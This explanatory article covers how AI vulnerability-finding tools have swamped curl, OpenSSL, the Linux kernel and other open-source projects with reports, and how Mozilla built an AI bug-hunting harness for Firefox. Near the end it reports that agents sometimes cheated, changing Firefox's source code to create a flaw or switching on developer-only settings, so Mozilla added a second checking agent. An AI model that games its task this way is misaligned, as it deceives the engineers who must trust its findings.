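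Google's open-source programme is hard to compare with curl because the reports Google called invalid may include real but harmless bugs as well as imaginary ones. Google kept paying for reports until October 2026, then complained that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. That suggests better tools do not get rid of bad reports while a project still pays for them. But if harmless bugs count as invalid, about 85% of curl's reports in April were invalid too. A fair test would compare two similar projects, one paying and one not, and count the reports in which nothing was true.

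On this evidence, ending the bounty probably reduced the number of invented reports, and better tools probably account for most of the increase in accurate ones. The rewards might have ended soon anyway, because the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded them, had paused its payouts by April, according to news Stenberg linked to in the letter of 11 April 2026.

There is also no sign that curl lost its good researchers. The team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November. In the letter of 12 June 2026, Stenberg expected to publish more in the first half of the year than in the previous three years combined. This fits the finding from HackerOne's data that the number of valid reports responds only weakly to pay. But curl is unusually famous, and a security company can advertise that it found a flaw in curl whether or not anyone pays for it. Finding a flaw in a useful but little-known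 library would bring less publicity to make up for the lack of pay.

### A month without reports

The security team did not grow as the number of reports multiplied, and Stenberg's slides from spring 2026 still list seven names. In May he was spending almost all his days on reports, and his wife voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. He wrote that the team could have ignored the queue, but its members felt responsible for software they had helped to put on so many devices. Other work suffered, and in the letter of 5 June 2026 he mentioned apologising to contributors for not finding time to review their changes.

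More money would have paid for more developers, but Stenberg did not expect to get it. He admitted he was jealous of projects that had once shipped a disastrous bug and then received funding for several full-time engineers. Two new sponsors joined in June at $1,000 a month each, which is welcome but not enough to pay for an engineer. Apple has shipped curl with its computers since 2001 and, according to Stenberg, has never sponsored the project or been a customer. The flood has at least slightly increased interest in one paid product, a series of older curl versions to which the maintainers add the latest security fixes. Those versions also mean more work, with 43 such patches needed for the December release alone.

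In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg then announced that the project would neither accept nor handle vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August. This was a risk because curl assigns its own CVE numbers, and organisations that do so must answer reports of some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg said that in the worst case the body above curl in the CVE system could assign a number.

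No such emergency arose. One person wrote to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored the email. Within days the maintainers felt relieved, and they went back to reviewing features and improving documentation. Stenberg had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, which might have given worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did. He concluded that commercial users had not been worried. They may also not have noticed the break, since many companies do not know that their products contain curl.

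Stenberg had feared an avalanche of reports in August, but only seven arrived in the first week, he wrote in his letter of 8 August 2026. Finders evidently had not been saving up a month's worth of reports. Other security teams he belongs to had no break that summer and saw little slowdown. It is not yet possible to tell whether attackers used the month to exploit something that a finder would otherwise have reported, but Stenberg said he would be surprised if they had.

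### What the AI companies' scans found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it described as too good at finding security flaws to release publicly right away. It offered early access to selected companies and, through the Linux Foundation, to open-source projects. Stenberg signed the contract but never received access, and someone who already had it ran a scan for him. He received the results on 6 May and described them in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026).

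The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and its report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", which only the model had confirmed so far. After several hours of checking, curl's team accepted one of the five, at low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the team judged the other to be just a bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, almost none of them false alarms. Stenberg later published all 35 findings, and the team had dealt with all of them by the time of the 3 July 2026 letter.

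The list was short partly because other AI tools had already scanned curl. In the previous eight to ten months, scans with tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", though he considers AI tools in general far better at finding flaws than the older code analysers. He also acknowledged that curl is a single project and that the model might do better elsewhere.

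The day with 18 reports came three days after his 11 May post. The timing suggests that publicity gave researchers some of the incentive a bounty would, since anyone who found another flaw could now claim to have beaten Anthropic's model. SecurityWeek (2026) attributed the discoveries that followed to a community effort after the Mythos result.

On 24 June the project released version 8.21.0 with fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 low. The previous record was 11, set in 2016 after an audit by the security firm Cure53, according to Security.NL's *Curl patcht recordaantal kwetsbaarheden, waaronder 25 jaar oud lek*. Aisle had reported six of the 18. One flaw had been in the code since March 2001, the oldest yet found in curl. In the letter of 26 June 2026 Stenberg proposed using the age of newly found flaws to tell when the wave is ending. The median age should drop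 sharply once researchers have found most of the old flaws, but it was still over six years.

By October, after about a year of work on curl, Aisle's engineers had found 35 of its published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. Stenberg praised the accuracy of the reports and credited the skilled people behind the company's tool. Aisle's engineers have also written several dozen changes to curl's code. Aisle therefore pays for the search, much of the checking and some of the repair, and it gets publicity in return. Stenberg did not say how many of Aisle's reports the team rejected, so the company's confirmation rate cannot be compared with those of the other scans.

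The publicity can target competitors, as in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), Aisle's account of events in late August. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Within days, Aisle had found six more vulnerabilities. In the letter of 5 September 2026, Stenberg confirmed that most of the reports then in the queue came from Aisle.

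On 15 September, three weeks after the empty result, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner service to find a flaw in how curl uploads data over HTTP/2, a widely used version of the web protocol. A hostile server could make curl use memory it had already released and, under rare conditions, run its own code on the user's machine. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it high, the first such rating since October 2023. They rated it high rather than critical because an attack would be extremely difficult and would most likely just crash the program. The Mythos scan in May had also covered HTTP/2 and reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities, so it missed this flaw if the flaw was already in the code.

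The team shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six to ship the fix on 14 October. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that paying support customers and the people who package curl for Linux would hear about it in advance. By the time of the 9 October 2026 letter, the release was due to fix 24 vulnerabilities, breaking the record set in June.

Because of this discovery, the project signed up for regular scans by OSS Scanner, which Anthropic runs on open-source code at its own expense. Early on 5 November, an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Most came with a way to reproduce the problem, and many with a proposed patch. Stenberg turned the 45 claimed vulnerabilities into separate reports with some scripting and a lot of manual work, and spread them over several days to avoid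 overloading his colleagues.

The team accepted five of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

| Scan in 2026 | Findings assessed | Accepted as vulnerabilities | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 20% |
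| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 | 5% |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 11% |

The middle row is from a week that an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits spent on curl in a collaboration with OpenAI. The rates don't rank the tools, because the list of 22 mixed vulnerabilities with lesser problems, while bugs were listed separately in the Mythos report. Counting all 35 Mythos findings would lower the Mythos rate to 3%. The code and curl's standards also changed between the scans. By November the curl team had begun to reject far-fetched cases that it would once have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities.

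OSS Scanner was right that a problem existed in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%. For ordinary reports the figure is about 58%, adding the 43% that are plain bugs to the spring confirmation rate. OSS Scanner did badly at telling vulnerabilities from plain bugs. Stenberg has the same complaint about AI-written reports in general, and about human ones.

All 41 problems needed someone's attention, and 11 were still waiting for a fix on 18 November. A few of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to read a very long report and write the fix. Most of the problems were also theoretical and had never affected a user. Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial. Another 25 arrived in the first week of December, all of low severity. In the letter of 5 December 2026, he said the team would not look at them until it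 had shipped the next release, for which it already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce.

### Minor flaws in the open

By then the project had changed its procedure again. Stenberg wrote in the letter of 24 October 2026 that about ten reports a day had come in for most of a week in mid-October, and he decided that something had to change. Since 26 October the project has asked people to post vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker on GitHub and to report only high and critical ones privately on HackerOne. Reporters who are unsure of the severity can still ask on HackerOne first. In recent years the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions as below high severity.

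Anyone can now follow how each report is assessed. A maintainer first tags it as awaiting judgement, then as a low-severity vulnerability, a medium-severity one or not a vulnerability, and anyone may argue for a different rating. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Scrutinize our assessments* that the team also drafts its advisories in public, but sends the details to the CVE catalogue only when it releases the fix, which may be several weeks later.

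In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hoped the rule would share the work of each report among more people, though he didn't expect it to reduce that work. Outsiders could help judge a report, write the patch or work out which version introduced the flaw. Whenever curl announced a batch of vulnerabilities, researchers immediately used AI models to search the fixes for omissions and similar mistakes, and he wanted them to do this before the release.

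Attackers can read the tracker too, and they now have longer to exploit a minor flaw before users receive the fix. Stenberg called this unfortunate but saw no way to avoid it, and the risk is why the rule covers only flaws below high severity. He had said in April that attackers could easily find many such flaws with the same AI tools as everyone else. If so, secrecy was protecting users less than it used to, at least for flaws that a common tool can find, though it still had some value for those that only a patient specialist would notice.

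Someone might also post a serious flaw in public by mistake. Stenberg thought this unlikely because researchers almost never understate what they have found. That seems right as long as they gain credit by exaggerating. A harder case is a flaw that looks minor alone but becomes dangerous when combined with another. Stenberg's October slides mention this technique, known as chaining.

The team also considered dismissing all low-severity reports. The CVE system prevents this, because a reporter can appeal, and another organisation will assign a number to a genuine vulnerability if curl refuses to. But the team can be stricter about which reports it accepts. Many recent ones rely on combinations of settings that no real program is likely to use, and Stenberg intends to refuse more of these on the ground that such flaws harm nobody. The CVE authorities gave him some support in June, when they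 upheld curl's refusal to assign a number in the project's first dispute, although he found the process opaque.

The early signs are mixed. In his letter of 21 November 2026, Stenberg reported that more than 200 people had contributed code during the year, a record, and that the public reports were giving newcomers something to work on. A report that turns out to be an ordinary bug also doesn't have to be moved. But he now spends more of his time reviewing what newcomers send. Many of them use AI, and some seem not to understand the changes they submit, so the project limits each contributor to two open proposals at a time. Most reports now arrive on GitHub, where they are harder to count, so it will be harder to judge whether the reporting rule is working.

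People who object to AI often tell Stenberg to ignore the slop. In a post of 22 October, he replied that the word no longer fits, because the reports are usually correct, though much too long. All of the hundreds that arrived in the preceding months had involved AI to some extent. Ignoring such reports would therefore mean ignoring every one, including the one about the flaw in HTTP/2 uploads, and leaving curl's users exposed to the vulnerabilities.

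He acknowledged that no law requires an open-source project to fix anything. But some of the maintainers sell support for curl, and secure releases are part of what their customers pay for. He added that those customers would not have come if the project had not already proved its quality.

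## OpenSSL and the Linux kernel: what outside funding relieves

Stenberg was jealous of projects that had shipped a disastrous bug and then received funding for several full-time engineers. The best-known example is OpenSSL, whose code encrypts a large share of the internet's traffic. Its bug, Heartbleed, became public in April 2014. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which might hold passwords or the secret keys that protect connections.

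### Before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL then had 11 developers, who donated much of their time. The foundation that handled its contracts employed only one of them full-time. According to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking*, the foundation had received $2,000 in donations the year before. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, estimated that this amount would buy about 20 hours of attention.

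The foundation also sold consulting and support, though never for more than $1 million a year. That money did little for security because companies paid for features they wanted. In a 2014 CNN report, reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list, Steve Marquess, who raised the foundation's money, said that nobody was paying for code review or audits. He estimated that the developers together did the work of perhaps two full-time employees. Anyone could read the code, but he told Communications of the ACM that this doesn't help if no one has the time or motivation to look at it.

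Marquess wanted at least half a dozen full-time staff. Early donations, mostly from individuals, came to about $9,000, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. Within weeks, nineteen companies promised almost $4 million to the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a new Linux Foundation fund for critical open-source projects. OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed* reports that the fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

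Two organisations now employ people to work on OpenSSL. The non-profit OpenSSL Foundation relies partly on donations. OpenSSL Foundation (2024) thanked Bloomberg, Microsoft and other sponsors for helping it expand its paid staff, and Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation programme that funds open-source security work, for paying for an audit. The other organisation, OpenSSL Corporation, sells support. It had grown to 21 staff, nearly doubling its capacity, with no income from donations or sponsorships, according to its own report (OpenSSL Corporation, 2026). The emergency money of 2014 helped, but much of the present team depends on paying customers, which many smaller projects don't have.

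OpenSSL's paid staff matter most for reviewing. In the project's 2026 statistics (OpenSSL, 2026), they wrote 62% of the code changes and did 78% of the reviews. Unaffiliated individuals wrote 25% of the changes but did only 3% of the reviews. More volunteers would probably contribute more code but do little of the reviewing.

Some old flaws went undiscovered for years despite the money. Three of the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed in January 2026 had entered the code between 1998 and 2000 and remained there after Heartbleed, through more than a decade of better funding.

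### Up to 70 reports a month

Before OpenSSL's October 2026 conference, Matt Caswell, executive director of the OpenSSL Foundation, said in Infosecurity Magazine that the project's security address now receives as many as 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine a month in 2025. The team had received a little over 400 vulnerability reports in the previous twelve months, which led to 43 CVEs. That averages about 33 reports a month, so much of the increase must be recent.

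Caswell called this roughly one report in ten, but that understates the share of reports that described a real vulnerability, because several people often report the same flaw and OpenSSL gives it one CVE. In its security advisory of 9 June, OpenSSL (2026) credited 18 separate reports for the first 11 vulnerabilities listed. If that ratio held all year, about 70 of the 400 reports, or 18%, described a real vulnerability. That is close to curl's 15% to 16% in April, so both projects may receive reports of similar quality.

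Robinson estimates that each report takes two to eight hours to assess. At 70 reports a month, OpenSSL would need roughly 1,680 to 6,720 hours a year, or about one to three full-time engineers, not counting the time to fix anything. At $100 an hour, that would cost between $168,000 and $672,000. OpenSSL can probably afford this on its current income, but it could not have handled the work in 2014, when it had the labour of two people in total.

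According to Caswell, reports that turn out to be harmless take about as much expert attention as real ones, and sometimes more. An engineer can confirm a vulnerability by finding one case in which an attack works, but to dismiss a report, the engineer has to be satisfied that no such case exists in any supported version with any reasonable settings. This is especially hard for a library, because the data that reaches it depends on other people's programs.

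One of the low-severity flaws from June illustrates the work. It can corrupt memory, but only when a program passes OpenSSL about half a gigabyte of hostile text. Before rating it, the team had to establish that neither network connections nor certificate handling could trigger it, which left only programs that call the faulty function directly or define their own text types. The team still accepted the flaw as a vulnerability. To reject the report, it would have had to rule out those programs as well.

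Other reports depend on a hidden assumption that the recipient has to spot. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, the maintainer who writes as defnull describes an attack that works only if somebody has already stolen the server's secret signing key. In another report, the demonstration calls an internal function directly, bypassing the checks that normally protect it. The code behaves as described in both reports, but neither shows a flaw that an outsider could use. An automatic test would probably accept the second report, because it would have no information about which functions outsiders can reach.

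Direct funding has relieved a related problem at OpenSSL, its backlog of public issues. Most of these have nothing to do with security, since the list includes bugs, feature requests and requests for better documentation. Ericson's *State of the OpenSSL community* listed reducing the backlog among the tasks for money from the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German public fund for open-source software. Arab 48's *اكتشاف الثغرات أسرع من إصلاحها* (2026) describes the result. In October 2025 the project closed about 500 old issues in bulk, many of them impossible to reproduce or about versions it no longer supported. The fund then paid for two engineers to help with the rest. OpenSSL resolved 1,188 issues in a year, not counting the bulk closure, but in most of the latest months people still opened more issues than it closed. The project attributed part of the increase to AI tools.

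Two more engineers are a large addition to a team of this size, and the backlog would presumably have grown faster without them. But new issues have kept arriving faster than the larger team can close them. Security fixes have also continued, and *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* (Kovacs, 2026) reported about a dozen more at the end of September.

### Why Aisle sends good reports

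Aisle, the start-up that has found more curl vulnerabilities than anyone else, had an even more striking run at OpenSSL.

| OpenSSL security release | Vulnerabilities published | Found by Aisle |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4 | 3 |
| January 2026 | 12 | 12 |
| April 2026 | 7 | 5 |

OpenSSL rated 16 of these 20 low severity, three moderate and one high. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that OpenSSL accepted fixes from Aisle for ten of the 20. Aisle's system also checks proposed changes to OpenSSL before they enter the code, and in 2025 it caught several flaws that would otherwise have shipped.

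In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (Fort, 2026), Aisle co-founder Stanislav Fort explained that the company had no reliable benchmark for a system as good as it wanted to build, so it used acceptance by maintainers of famous software as the test. He argued that maintainers' agreement to a CVE is convincing because they have many reasons to refuse one. The article about the 20 findings ends by offering the same system to businesses. OpenSSL's leaders praised the quality of Aisle's reports. The security expert Bruce Schneier also discussed the January findings on his widely read blog, where he quoted Aisle's own account and agreed with it (*AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, Schneier, 2026).

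This changes the reporter's incentives described in the first section. A bounty hunter can profit from a hundred reports if one earns a reward, but Aisle gains nothing from a rejected report, and a stream of them would annoy the maintainers whose approval it advertises. Aisle therefore pays people to review its reports and fixes for high-profile projects by hand, although Fort wrote that this rarely changes anything. As at curl, Aisle pays for much of the checking, and here it also wrote fixes for half of its findings.

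Fort's articles leave out the rejected reports, so Aisle's confirmation rate is as unclear for OpenSSL as for curl. A company that sells vulnerability management also has reason to make a finding sound serious. OpenSSL rated one of the April flaws low severity because an attacker could use it only in narrow circumstances. The US government's vulnerability database listed the same flaw as critical, at 9.1 out of 10, and Fort reported both ratings.

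Aisle also has more competition now. It reported that flaw on 6 January, and Anthropic reported it independently on 10 March, four weeks before OpenSSL released the fix. Researchers from Tencent, Seoul National University and the security firm Praetorian were among those who reported other flaws fixed in the same release. Aisle was the only finder of one of the first eleven vulnerabilities in the June advisory, and the second of three to report another.

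### Many finders, the same flaws

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a more severe version of this problem. In May 2026 its creator, Linus Torvalds, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Help Net Security quotes him advising people who find a bug with AI to assume that somebody else has found it too. He asked them to read the documentation, write a patch and add something to what the AI produced.

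GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) describes Torvalds as a fan of AI tools and reports that he made the complaint in the release notes for a test version of the kernel. The project also published new rules for reports made with AI. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* describes a switch from the private list to a public system. People who report privately can't see one another's reports, so even a careful finder can't check for duplicates. Publishing the reports lets finders check, but attackers also learn about the flaws sooner. curl accepted the same trade-off for minor vulnerabilities.

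Like Stenberg, Willy Tarreau sees less point in secrecy than before. He maintains HAProxy, which distributes web traffic among servers, and says in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that maintainers are gradually giving up secrecy for flaws that widely available tools can find. His project, too, has received reports of the same flaw on several days in a row.

Extra searchers add reports faster than they add knowledge, as a small calculation shows. Let *p* be the chance that one searcher finds a particular flaw, and *k* the number of searchers, working independently. Then:

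chance that at least one of them finds it = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Adding up these chances for every flaw gives the expected number of different flaws found. Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws and an AI tool finds 30 of them in an average search. In one version, every flaw is equally easy to find. In the other, each searcher has a 70% chance of finding each of 40 easy flaws and a 1 in 30 chance of finding each of 60 hard ones.

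| Searchers | Reports | Different flaws, all equally easy | Different flaws, 40 easy and 60 hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 150 | 83 | 49 |
| 10 | 300 | 97 | 57 |
| 20 | 600 | 100 | 70 |

The last column is probably closer to reality, since people who use the same tool tend to find the same easy flaws. In that column, going from 10 to 20 searchers produces 300 more reports but only about 12 new flaws, so the maintainers read about 25 more reports for each new flaw. Even at ten minutes each, the 288 duplicates would take them 48 hours. One person using a different method, with a good chance of finding the hard flaws, would help far more than another ten people with the same tool.

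Duplicate reports do have some value. If four people find a flaw within a few weeks, attackers can probably find it too, so the maintainers have a reason to fix it first. The June advisory includes such a flaw, which could make OpenSSL accept forged encrypted messages. Reports of it arrived on 12 March, 17 April, 27 May and 28 May, and the fix came out on 9 June.

Those dates also suggest that slow repairs create duplicates, because people keep searching code that still contains the flaw. If so, money that speeds up repairs would also reduce the number of reports, but it wouldn't solve the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu* notes that the kernel has many full-time contributors and company-employed developers, and duplicates still overwhelmed its security list.

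### The money of 2026 and whom it reaches

In March 2026, after the flood of reports, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, GitHub and Amazon's cloud company AWS pledged a total of $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, both part of the Linux Foundation. ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source 'AI slop' reports* reports that GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund would receive another $5.5 million for training and expertise, partly as credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

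At $100 per maintainer hour, the $12.5 million pledge would buy 125,000 hours, or the work of about 60 engineers for a year. That could cover assessing reports at 20 to 75 projects as busy as OpenSSL. But the pledge covers much more than maintainers' wages. OpenSSF's output in 2026 includes a guide to writing secure Python code and an event where dozens of projects reached a common security standard, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members*. Such work may prevent future flaws without helping maintainers answer current reports.

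Some grants pay for identifiable work. Alpha-Omega's *AO Quarterly Report 2025 Q3* (2025) reports that Pierre Pronchery led the effort to move FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, to a version of OpenSSL supported until 2030. Germany's Sovereign Tech programme funds work even more directly, through a 2026 fellowship that supports 14 maintainers, community managers and technical writers, according to OSS Funded (2026).

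Companies also formed at least five coalitions within about two months, and a report in Infosecurity Magazine describes whom they serve. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced by far the largest sum, $5 billion, along with 20,000 engineers, for a coalition called Lightwell. Large banks were among its first users. Customers send in vulnerabilities they have found with powerful AI models, and Red Hat writes patches for the versions they use. It coordinates the fixes with the original projects, so other users may benefit too, but paying customers decide which flaws get attention.

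Athena, run by the security company Chainguard, began after two banks found more flaws in open-source packages than they could fix. Members pool their findings, and Chainguard repairs the software privately and gives members the corrected versions before the flaws become public. Chainguard's chief executive said Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities by early July. NIST completed nearly 42,000 catalogue entries in its busiest year, so it is very unlikely that maintainers had accepted and fixed all the vulnerabilities Athena processed.

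The Linux Foundation's Akrites has the closest connection to maintainers. It plans a shared security incident response team and a common procedure for coordinated disclosure. A fourth coalition, OSERA, comes from a Linux Foundation forum for financial companies, and Nvidia introduced a fifth, the Open Secure AI Alliance.

In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to build a clearinghouse where finders can report vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The cybersecurity agency CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department are due to take part. The White House said the programme would use the government's existing authorities and resources, which suggests little new money for maintainers. A single clearinghouse could still save maintainers time by merging duplicate reports before anyone contacts a project. If there were several competing clearinghouses,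 projects could receive duplicates again unless the clearinghouses shared their reports.

| Source | Promised resources | What maintainers get |
|---|---|---|
| AI and cloud companies | $12.5 million | Grants, tools and training through Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF |
| GitHub's fund | $5.5 million, partly cloud credits | Training and expertise |
| Lightwell | $5 billion and 20,000 engineers | Some fixes, chosen by customers' needs |
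| Akrites | Shared response team | Help with incidents and disclosure |
| Gold Eagle | Existing federal resources | Possibly fewer duplicates |
| Sovereign Tech Fund, at OpenSSL | Two engineers | Those engineers' working time |

Money is also very unevenly distributed among open-source organisations. In 2024, the Linux Foundation took in $292,217,236, about 123 times the $2,379,402 that went to the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsorships. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) takes these figures from six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The Linux Foundation supports many projects and activities, so its total income doesn't show how many hours anyone spends on security reports, and Apache's income leaves out the work of volunteers. The figures show who can hire people,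 and a volunteer project outside both foundations may be unable to hire anyone.

### Whether grants are enough

Caswell wants businesses to treat support for open source as part of their own resilience rather than as charity. He argues that regulation can't maintain software, and holds up Germany's direct investment as an example for Britain. He has an interest in this argument because he leads an organisation that receives such funding, but the two engineers at OpenSSL are decent evidence for his view. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that efforts to secure open source only by finding and disclosing flaws, without regard to projects' ability to respond, will probably fail.

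A recent emergency in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, also supports the argument. In October 2026, researchers disclosed two serious flaws in the language. The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee, its executive director, and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Reuters' *PHP Foundation 'under-funded' with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*. The underlying problem was discovered in 2024, but work on a fix stalled and restarted repeatedly, probably for lack of money, according to Tom's Hardware. During the emergency, the foundation's funding let several people work on the fix full-time, which it said would otherwise have been impossible.

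Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said in March that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams. He didn't oppose the $12.5 million, but he wanted OpenSSF to use its resources to help overworked maintainers with triage. There are good reasons to agree. New employees need time to learn a project's code, and Caswell says the supply of people with the right expertise isn't growing as fast as the number of reports. A grant to one project also doesn't stop twenty people from reporting the same flaw, whereas a shared team could merge their reports and reject obvious junk for many projects at once.

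A shared team still needs somebody who knows OpenSSL to decide whether a strange sequence of function calls breaks one of its security guarantees. Direct funding seems better for that work, particularly if it lasts long enough for people to become experts. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants companies to contribute both money and people (Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*). Staff on loan from a company could suit projects that can't employ anyone themselves.

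Neither kind of help makes users install the fix. When the PHP patches came out, nearly 73% of installations were running versions the project no longer supported.

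## Firefox: AI bug-finding with a paid security team

Firefox's code is as public as curl's or OpenSSL's, so anyone can use an AI model to search it for flaws. But Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, employs engineers to repair the code and a security team that looks for flaws every day. Comparing the two projects therefore helps to show whether curl's trouble came mainly from its open code or from a shortage of people. Mozilla should have struggled in much the same way if open code was the main problem, but coped better if the cause was a lack of staff.

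Firefox has tens of millions of lines of code and curl has 178,000, so the number of flaws in one is weak evidence about the other.

### Two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6

The first campaign grew out of a test of Anthropic's models. By late 2025, the company's Opus 4.5 could solve nearly every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that asks models to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that they built a harder test from old Firefox vulnerabilities, and that Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of them. Because some of those vulnerabilities may have been in the model's training data, the researchers then asked it to find new ones in the current version of Firefox.

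The team began with the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Three Anthropic researchers checked the finding before the team sent it to Mozilla with a proposed patch. By then the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

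After a few more reports, Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one, including crashes that might have nothing to do with security. This meant Mozilla took on much of the checking at its own expense, which few volunteer projects could offer to do.

In two weeks the model scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025.

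confirmation rate = 22 ÷ 112 = 19.6%

reports reviewed per confirmed vulnerability = 112 ÷ 22 = 5.1

Mozilla reviewed eight reports for each high-severity vulnerability. The confirmation rate is a little higher than curl's 15% to 16% in April, but it is a poor measure of how often the model was wrong, because Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* describes the other 90 findings as bugs too. Mozilla has fixed most of them. Some were failed assertions (internal checks that stop the program when something unexpected happens), which fuzzers often find. The model also found kinds of logic errors that fuzzers had missed.

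Neither organisation published the cost of the search or the hours Mozilla spent on checking. Pesoli and colleagues estimated the cost of checking from the hourly figures in their cost model:

112 reports × 0.5 to 2 hours × $100 to $250 an hour = $5,600 to $56,000

That comes to between $255 and $2,545 per confirmed vulnerability, which they stress is a sensitivity check and not a measurement. If the search itself cost $5,000 to $20,000, a range they chose only for orientation, it would add $227 to $909 per vulnerability.

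Checking the reports probably took an amount of time towards the low end of the estimate, because they came with minimal test cases that let Mozilla's staff reproduce each problem quickly. Mozilla could manage even the high end of 224 hours, which is less than three people working full-time for two weeks. The estimate excludes the time spent on repairs, though, and Mozilla repaired most of the ordinary bugs as well as the vulnerabilities.

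### Mozilla builds its own pipeline

Mozilla had tried AI code review with older models such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5, but they raised too many false alarms to use at scale. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the improvement since then to better models and to harnesses that make a model test its own findings. After fixing the flaws Anthropic reported in February, Mozilla's engineers built a harness on top of their existing fuzzing systems. They started with Opus 4.6, watching it search for sandbox escapes and adjusting its instructions. Once that worked, they ran many searches in parallel.

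Firefox has tens of thousands of files, so the engineers first have to decide where to look. *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026) describes their method, based on an interview with Brian Grinstead, a senior Mozilla engineer. A model gives each file one score for how likely it is to contain a memory-safety error and another for how easily a web page could reach its code. Mozilla also considers whether earlier runs have already explored the file heavily or found only duplicates there.

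Each search runs on its own temporary virtual machine and focuses on one file. Mozilla tells the AI agent that the file contains a security bug and asks it to find the evidence. The agent writes a web page intended to trigger the bug and opens it in a special build of Firefox that detects memory errors. If the page doesn't trigger an error, the agent uses the result to write another. For one flaw, in how Firefox handles captions in web forms, the agent failed thirteen times before writing a page that worked.

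Agents sometimes cheat at this task. Grinstead described runs in which the agent changed Firefox's source code to create a vulnerability, or switched on unrealistic settings meant only for developers. A second agent therefore examines each demonstration before an engineer sees it. The only source change Mozilla allows is for an agent looking for a way out of the sandbox, which may alter the code that runs inside it, because such an attack assumes that a hostile page has already taken control there.

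Mozilla then removes duplicates of known bugs and triages the rest. It speeds up triage by rating severity largely from the type of error. If the test page causes a use-after-free, for example, Mozilla usually rates the flaw high without trying to build an attack, because it assumes somebody could build one with enough effort. Mozilla's engineers consider their time better spent finding and fixing more flaws. The curl team also weighs how hard each flaw is to trigger, so a "high" rating can mean quite different things at the two projects.

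A flaw with a high severity rating can also be hard to turn into a usable attack. Ben Asher and colleagues spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have Opus 4.6 exploit the flaws from the first campaign. The model succeeded in two cases, both in a test version of the browser without the sandbox and some other protections.

Once a finding passes the checks, another agent proposes a patch. The harness applies it, rebuilds Firefox and reopens the same test page. If Firefox no longer crashes, the patch fixes at least that case. An engineer still reviews every patch. In one instance the agent's fix was correct, but the reviewer recognised the same mistake in several related places and expanded the patch to cover them all. Other staff test the fixes and manage their release.

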